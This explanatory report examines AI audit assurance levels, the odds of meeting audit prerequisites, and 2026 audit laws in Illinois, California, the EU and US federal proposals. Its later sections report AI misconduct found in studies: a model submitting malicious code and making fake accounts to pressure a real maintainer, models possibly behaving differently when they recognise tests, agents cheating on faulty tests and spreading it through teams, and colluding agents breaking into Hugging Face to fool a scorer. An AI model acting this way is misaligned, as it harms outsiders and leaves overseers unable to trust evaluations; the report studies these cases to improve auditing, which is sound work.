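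But a system can change while its weights stay the same, for example when someone edits the system prompt. In January, Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect such changes. An auditor inside the company could detect more of them. US bank and nuclear regulators already place inspectors inside the institutions they oversee, and AI auditors could do the same without new technology. This would require many trusted people, though, and they would struggle to keep up with a system that engineers change several times a day.

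Another option is a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. It could send auditors a small signal agreed in advance, such as confirmation that a data centre is still running the audited model, without giving them or anyone else a way in.

### How to make a projection that others can check

A more transparent projection would list what has to happen, define what would count as success, and give each item a probability by a fixed date. For an AAL-3 audit that could begin by the end of March 2027, the list might start like this:

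| Prerequisite | What would count as success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Auditors can rule out hidden training runs above an agreed size | 60% |
| Confidentiality | Auditors can examine one of the largest models without exposing its secrets | 60% |
| Monitoring | Auditors learn of any important change to a system within a day | 60% |

The probabilities are only for illustration. Each item is more likely than not, but if the three are independent, the chance of having all of them in time is

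0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22.

A fourth prerequisite at 60%, such as enough trained auditors, would lower the combined probability to 13%. People who consider the obstacles one at a time and find each manageable can easily become too optimistic about the date.

The prerequisites are probably not independent, because all three need money. Suppose there is an even chance of a large investment, and that each prerequisite has a 90% chance of success with the investment and a 30% chance without it. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the joint probability becomes

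0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.38.

The chance is 73% with the investment and less than 3% without it. Brundage and colleagues' dates also depend on investment. Their estimate for AAL-3, "possibly early 2027, if significant investment begins soon", may be reasonable even if AAL-3 is unlikely by then, because the investment may not come.

Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If the three projects need the same few hundred specialists, success in one may delay the others. If each of three items has a 60% probability, their joint probability can be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how they are related.

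The chance that all the prerequisites are met can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, however closely they are linked. Based on the evidence from 2026, someone might give completeness a 10% chance of being met by March 2027, and confidentiality and monitoring 50% each. The chance of meeting all three by then is 2.5% if they are independent and at most 10% if they aren't.

This may be too pessimistic, because auditors could achieve completeness without new technology, for example by working inside the company and paying employees to report anything hidden. If that had a separate 30% chance of being good enough, the chance of completeness by either route would be

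1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37,

and the joint probability, again assuming independence, would rise from 2.5% to about 9%. In this example, trying the low-tech methods helps more than waiting for the high-tech ones. Brundage and colleagues do recommend pilots of both, although they doubt that the low-tech methods would work on a large scale.

### How the dates looked by December 2026

The projected date for AAL-2 has passed, but it is hard to say whether the projection was right, because it concerned what auditors could do, and an audit can be feasible without anyone carrying it out. The best-known outside work of the summer falls short of AAL-2. The August pilot tested one small model's answers. Separately, three researchers working with METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research, they spent six days on OpenAI's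 premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. Their access was unusually deep, but an AAL-2 audit takes months, and the terms agreed with OpenAI did not let them investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The conditions for AAL-2 were met late and only in part. The pilot provided a way to protect secrets, but only at the end of August and on a single chip. Developers have become more willing to let auditors in. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September important AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and examines how to make the results of that access useful.

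An AAL-3 audit lasts several years, so "early 2027" can only mean that auditors could start one by then. Even that is unlikely given the methods demonstrated by the end of 2026, unless a developer agrees to a mostly low-tech version. AAL-4 by late 2027 looks even less likely, because developers would have about a year to build something like Cankaya's system, which was a draft in June, have independent testers attack it, and install it.

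Nobody defined "significant investment", so it is also hard to say whether that condition was met. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, about enough to pay for one or two years of a single AAL-3 audit. More money could come from businesses that have reason to want audits. Brundage told Kahn that insurers were moving quickly and that investors might demand audits before putting large sums into AI companies. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to pay for outside audits from January 2028, but that is after the projected date for AAL-4.

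### Whether faster AI progress brings faster assurance

These dates might still be too late, because AI can improve very quickly. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

Better models should speed up some assurance work. Rebuilding Google's code so that AVERI could approve it was too large a task for the partners' engineers, but AI is getting good at this kind of task. Models can also help prove that monitoring software does what its designers intended, search company records for contradictions, and attack a verification system to find its weaknesses. If engineering were the only obstacle, rapid progress in AI would be a good reason to expect the higher levels sooner.

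However, much of the remaining work doesn't depend on engineering. Lawyers still have to agree on contracts, companies have to let auditors in, and guards have to watch the data centres. Institutions can also be slow. For example, the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act published the first one more than a year after their deadline. Confidential testing took two years to get from GPT-2 to a small commercial model on one chip.

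Faster progress also makes the auditor's task harder. If a developer doubles its computing power, the same unexplained 10% can hide a training run twice as large, so auditors have to halve the unexplained share to give the same assurance. More capable models may also try to mislead the auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit through sophisticated scheming, and that auditors would eventually need methods to rule it out. Auditors who use AI to keep up have to decide whether to trust it, especially if the best model comes from the company they are auditing.

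Rapid AI progress is therefore a stronger reason to expect that people will need AAL-3 early than that auditors will be able to provide it early. A legislator who wants to require AAL-3 would do better to make the requirement depend on a successful pilot than on the projected date.

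## How laws turn assurance into duties

The main AI laws of 2026 name no AAL, so legislators have not yet had to decide whether to wait for such a pilot. These laws require or encourage outside checks and mostly let others decide how deep the checks go.

A law that requires an audit has to specify seven things: who must undergo it, what standard the auditor applies, who may conduct it, what the auditor may see, how often it happens, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad. If legislators leave one out, the developer and its auditor will settle it in their contract. For example, if a law requires a yearly audit but gives the auditor no right of access, the developer can limit the auditor to its published documents.

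By December 2026, Illinois was the only US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California had written rules for auditors, the EU had separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

| | Illinois | California | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
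| Who must undergo a check | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of models with systemic risk, if they signed a code of practice | The signatories, by their own promise |
| Standard | One section of the Act, which includes keeping to the developer's own framework | State law | The AI Act's requirements | The systemic risks covered by the code | The company's own controls |
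| Who checks | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor, from 2029 | Usually the developer itself | Independent evaluators; the Commission can also test | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary | No right of access in SB 813 | Technical documentation, and more for an outside body | Enough to test the model; the Commission can demand more | Not specified |
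| How often | Every year | Not specified | Before sale and after substantial changes | Around release, with later updates | Not specified |
| Who sees the result | The state and the public, after redactions | The client | The developer, and authorities on request | The Commission | A committee of the board |
| After a bad result | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | Nothing automatic | No sale until the developer fixes the fault; fines | Fines or limits on market access | The committee sees that the company fixes the fault |

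### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

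The Illinois General Assembly has enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, a developer above the Act's compute and revenue thresholds must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The triage assistant's developer is too small now, so this example assumes that it has grown past both thresholds by 2028.

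The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the report that a developer publishes with each new model, and the summaries it sends to the state, normally every three months, about risks from using its models internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied without checking whether it had reported an incident on time, unless the developer had promised timely reporting in its framework.

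The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying, note-taking and removing documents. These precautions against theft are sensible, but they could conflict with the Act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards, because accountants' standards require an auditor to keep a record of the evidence behind each conclusion. The auditor and the developer would have to agree on where to store that record and who could see it.

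The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

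The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They may request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The drafters probably expected officials to receive some full copies, because the Act exempts any such copies from public records requests.

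### No level of assurance in the Illinois text

The Act doesn't specify an AAL or any of the assurance levels accountants use. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants have standards for both reasonable and limited assurance, so the reference doesn't show which is required. A statement that a developer has substantially complied sounds like the positive conclusion of a reasonable assurance engagement. But an auditor who wrote only that they had found nothing to suggest otherwise might argue that this was enough, and the attorney general would have to decide whether to object.

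An Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale either. It covers more than an AAL-1 audit, because it includes the developer's governance and all its frontier models, not just one system. It may also be less thorough, because Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to test a model, while an AAL-1 auditor would run some private tests. Suppose the triage assistant's developer promised in its framework to test whether each of its models helps with cyberattacks. The Illinois auditor could read the test results, confirm that staff ran the tests before each release, and sign the report without querying any model.

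The required description of methods partly makes up for this. A reader who learns that the auditor spent two weeks with documents can give the conclusion less weight, unless the developer has redacted that part. Low and Boo's experiment suggests that such descriptions help people tell levels of assurance apart, but the descriptions in the experiment included a standard comparison with the other level. Illinois auditors will each write their own description, and readers will have to make the comparison themselves.

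Legislators also had to decide whether enough competent auditors would exist. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. After Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns, amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Didech is probably right if an audit consists mainly of checking records and procedures, which accounting firms routinely do. If auditors had to run their own tests on frontier models, the supply would look much smaller, because few people specialise in that work.

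### Checking a company against its own framework

The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The Act lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, but then requires the developer to keep to them.

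Two hypothetical developers each finish a model that can carry out nine of 100 cyberattack tasks. The first had promised not to release any model that could do more than five. The second had promised to "consider cyber risks and apply proportionate safeguards". Both release their models. The auditor finds that the first developer broke its framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and that the second complied, even though the models are equally dangerous and the first developer's promise was more useful.

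The first developer could also have raised its limit from five tasks to ten before the release, and the auditor would then have found that it complied. The Act allows such changes and gives the developer 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification.

A company's lawyers will therefore tend to advise it to make vague promises. The Act limits this by requiring the company to cover all ten subjects, make its framework public, and publish a reason for any change. Customers and journalists can compare frameworks and see which developers have committed to a number. But an auditor might still have to report that a company followed its framework, even if the auditor found it too vague to be useful.

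Auditors of large American public companies face a similar task when they report on internal financial controls, but those companies must judge their controls against a recognised framework that they did not write. Frontier AI has no equally settled framework. The Act would allow for one, since it requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but a developer could comply by describing a modest use of them.

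The audit is still worth having, because a competent auditor can find out whether the triage assistant's developer really tests each model before release or skips the tests when staff are late. Nobody outside the company could otherwise tell. The report would support the claim "This company does what its framework describes", but a hospital would have to read the framework to learn whether that is reassuring. Buyers of Windows 2000 had the same problem when they saw the level on its certificate without the assumptions behind it.

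### What a violation costs in Illinois

A developer is liable for failing to have the audit done and for any violation the report reveals, such as a breach of its framework or a misleading public statement, but a bad report is not itself a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a memo from a law firm that advises technology companies, warns developers that audit reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits. This risk makes the audit more effective, but it also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

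The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose at most 0.2% of it for a first violation, and one with $50 billion would lose at most 0.002%. Under the EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover, the larger company could owe $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the higher Illinois cap.

Low penalty caps also limit how deep an audit the state could compel. If Illinois required AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues expected to cost several million dollars a year, a developer might save money by skipping the audit and paying the penalty. Well-known companies would probably want to avoid the publicity, and the attorney general could pursue other violations at the same time. Even so, a legislature that wants deeper audits will have to raise the penalties along with the requirements.

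### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. A similar New York law, also without an audit duty, takes effect in January 2027.

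On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws about the auditors. Under the first, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must work out by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations". An applicant must show that it has the expertise and independence to assess the risks of AI systems, and must propose the tests and methods it would use. The agency can suspend or remove an organisation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

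No developer has to hire one of these organisations, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author calls it a voluntary and flexible framework in a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does offer a small inducement, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

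The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The legislature softened the bill's rules on independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, according to the versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

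Under both laws, a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", separate from legal compliance. That was the closest California came to recognising two grades of audit, but the final text covers only compliance. An evaluator who only tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack is probably not doing a covered audit and so wouldn't have to register.

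Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors, while California will have a register but doesn't require frontier developers to buy audits. California's criteria for verifiers are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so Illinois developers could use them to choose an auditor, but the register may come a year too late for the first audits. OpenAI supported both California bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still being developed.

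Virginia's HB 797 only directs the legislature's technology commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped legislators with the bills in Illinois and California, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that it expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes well.

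### Self-assessment and outside evaluation in the EU

The EU's high-risk rules are the most detailed of the group, but in most cases they don't require an outside check. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43, developers of most systems listed in Annex III do the assessment themselves. A biometric system, such as face recognition, needs an outside body to assess it unless the developer has followed the official technical standards. A system that changes substantially needs a new assessment.

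The triage assistant is on the list, so its developer could assess it alone. But if the assistant is also a medical device that needs outside approval under EU product law, the body that examines the device will also check whether it meets the AI requirements. Vietnam, by comparison, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

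For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It doesn't require outside evaluators, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does commit its signatories to using them. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because there are few such evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms could easily qualify for it, since evaluators may turn the work down.

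The Commission is a stronger check than the code. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access for them. These experts don't depend on the developer for their next contract, but they examine only the models the Commission selects.

The EU's rules for online platforms show that a law can specify a level of assurance. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and the detailed rules for those audits call for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit. The auditors have to judge how well a platform handles risks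 to things like elections and children's wellbeing, a subject nearly as unsettled as AI safety.

The UK has no legal duty to audit AI systems. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government chose to develop the profession first, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. It saw certification of individual auditors as a promising later step. This approach avoids licensing people to apply methods that don't work yet, but it gives a British hospital no way to insist on an audit if a supplier refuses.

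### Federal action in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but said the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The administration has not published the framework for testing the models. The government may learn a great deal from the tests, but outsiders can't tell what the testers looked for or what would have counted as failing.

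On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
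2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer has a better focus than the Illinois audit because its auditor checks whether the controls work. A developer can follow its own framework exactly while its safeguards fail, and this check should notice the failure. The Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls, but the Act doesn't define the term, and its only example is whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

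The accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. In the meantime, the outside auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to tell anyone else what the auditor found.

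The accord is also unlikely to relieve developers of their duties in Illinois. The state will let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own. The accord is a voluntary promise, so it doesn't meet that condition.

Congress could change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government would go beyond that:

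- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators who work inside a company would resemble the resident auditors of AAL-3, except that the government would employ them. The MONITOR Act would give checks the most force, because a developer could not release a model without satisfying the regulator. Under the Illinois law, a developer can release a model first and learn of an auditor's objections months later.

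A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire verifiers for audits, and the federal government would license and oversee those verifiers, according to DLA Piper. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### How much a law should specify

Legislators have good reasons to leave technical detail out of a statute. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. A general duty lets them act early and learn from the results. Evaluation methods are also unreliable. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy stress that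 it is hard to build a test that measures what the assessor wants to know, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. A law that prescribed particular tests in January 2026 would have left out the confidential testing that Google DeepMind and AVERI first tried on a commercial model in August.

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards were late, whereas Illinois doesn't have to wait for a standard to be written.

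A general duty may produce audits that have little in common except the name. Desai raises this objection to the accord, which doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She adds that a favourable report can mislead without containing anything false if the evaluator finds nothing wrong within a narrow agreed scope and customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm would gain business from stricter qualifications, but her argument doesn't depend on that. New York City's law on hiring tools shows how easily a poorly scoped audit duty can leave behaviour largely unchanged.

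The objection applies less to Illinois, which deals with payment, financial ties, competence and access. But Illinois leaves the depth of the audit open, so a developer that wants a formality can look for an auditor willing to just read documents for two weeks. The state has no equivalent of the technicians who remeasured the chimneys in Gujarat. If every report in 2028 finds substantial compliance, officials won't easily know whether the developers behaved well or the auditors were lenient.

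Legislators can specify how much assurance an audit must provide without prescribing the tests. Tests go out of date, but the required level of assurance, meaning how sure the auditor must be, can stay the same while the methods change. The EU's platform audits have such a requirement. A statute could likewise require reasonable assurance that an AI developer's safeguards work, and leave an expert body to decide each year what evidence that takes. After Enron, the US Congress did something similar for financial audits, imposing the duties and leaving the detailed auditing standards to a new board.

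If a law named an assurance level that auditors couldn't reach, an auditor who had to give an opinion anyway would be tempted to overstate the evidence. Reasonable assurance may be achievable now for a claim such as "Staff test every model before release", at least for the models the auditor knows about, but it may not be for "None of our models gives real help with a cyberattack". A better rule would let the auditor report a lower level for the second kind of claim and require the published summary to give the reasons.

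From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must send the legislature a yearly report that can recommend amendments to the Act. By then the agency should have some of the first audit reports, including what each auditor examined and how, unless the developers have redacted those parts.

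## Why an assurance conclusion expires

An assurance conclusion expires when the evidence behind it no longer supports it, even if the auditor made no mistakes. An expired conclusion may still be true, but nobody has checked whether it is. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so some of the summaries that Illinois requires may be out of date when developers publish them.

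Suppose an auditor reported in March that they found no evidence that the model inside the triage assistant gives real help with a cyberattack. By September, someone may have tried harder than the auditor did to get such help. The model may have behaved well in March only because it recognised the audit. The developer may since have connected it to new tools, or a customer may be running 500 copies that share their work.

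### When someone tries harder than the auditor did

Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do during a test. If the model fails, the result depends on that effort as well as on the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI abilities, states that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's abilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

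Much of the effort is computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed five million tokens, 78 times the usual limit of about 64,000. On FrontierMath they allowed ten million instead of the usual one million. A model could summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room and submit one answer after another. In some runs it learned after each answer whether it was right.

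The larger budgets raised scores substantially on both of these tests and in cybersecurity, but less on some other tests. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a test with a small, fixed budget can understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, and a determined attacker might get more out of the same models. An attacker can also tell whether each break-in attempt succeeded.

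An assurance conclusion can also expire when the software around the model changes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores combine the model's own ability with the effect of its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and manages its steps. If another team writes a better scaffold in June, an accurate score from March becomes too low, although the model hasn't changed.

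Auditors working above AAL-1 have more time and better access for elicitation, but they cannot use methods that have not been invented yet. They can make a finding last longer by stating the effort behind it, for example, "The model completed none of our 50 attack tasks with ten million tokens per task." That statement will stay true, but it will reassure people less as computing gets cheaper.

### When a model recognises the test

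A model may behave better than it would in use if it detects that someone is testing its conduct, or worse if it classifies its targets as fake. In either case, the auditor is not measuring its ordinary behaviour.

In 2025, METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, partly to find out whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* concluded that this was unlikely. METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading also depended on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which METR had to take partly on trust.

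In July 2026, AISI ran several models on a cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in all, with access to the real internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026), which published its findings about the model's conduct in October.

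Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They added evidence to the summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

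After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still went on to attack in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still did so in three runs out of 25.

An auditor who had only asked the model questions would therefore have come away with the wrong impression. An AAL-1 auditor could have caught the problem by giving it long tasks like AISI's, since that level already includes the model's chain of thought and the ability to switch off filters. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is

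1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The auditor would need to choose the right kind of test, and to run it where the model couldn't hurt anyone.

Later models are harder to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models in them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or less, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results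 from its tools were fabricated.

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would cause. That result could stop holding as soon as the obstacles disappear or a more capable successor overcomes them.

An AAL-1 auditor of a model like Opus 5.5 would see a good result but have little way to tell why it was good. At AAL-2, auditors can search the model's internals for signs that it is adjusting its behaviour to the test. At AAL-3, they can also monitor ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But AAL-3 auditors trust that monitoring, and it may miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's warning that, in a similar incident at the company, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

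### When the system changes after the audit

Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes in the settings around a model, such as a new source of search results. After such a change, an earlier audit may describe a version of the product that is no longer in use.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well an audit's findings hold after a year. In September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, Facchini asked models from five companies whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. By the second round, the companies had retired two of the four models tested in 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth still had its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The retired models' successors shared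 the preference to different degrees. The 2025 audit was still right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. Buyers often can't see such changes, and New York City's law on hiring tools lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year.

Further training can give a model new abilities without changing its name. AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Anyone relying on tests of the earlier version would probably have underestimated the later one.

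Outsiders can add abilities too, if they have the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This worked as a safeguard, but fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, could undo it. An auditor could correctly find that such a model lacks an ability, and an outsider could add it the following week.

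AAL-2 includes a check that the audited model matches the one customers use, but this would catch a swapped model only on the day of the check. AAL-3 auditors have automated monitors that look for such changes all year.

### When many copies work together

Most tests examine one copy of a model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much such tests can miss. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty. An agent could pass the faulty test only by writing code to fit it, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

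When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in both cases.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, and 30% were cheating without warnings.

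Prompt wording, as well as teamwork, caused agents to cheat. In another experiment, Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Many developers would consider a one-sentence change to a prompt too small to tell an auditor about.

The results come from one kind of task, and the models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid gave the large networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An auditor therefore can't assume that cheating will spread in every team, but also can't rule it out by testing agents one at a time.

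Vaid used released models without special access, so an AAL-1 auditor could have run the same experiments. But no AAL specifically requires tests of groups of agents. If the developer has only tested single agents, an AAL-2 auditor who repeats a sample of those tests won't test groups either. AAL-3 monitoring might detect cheating in the developer's own teams of agents, but only after it had begun.

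### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which it meant to keep its agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

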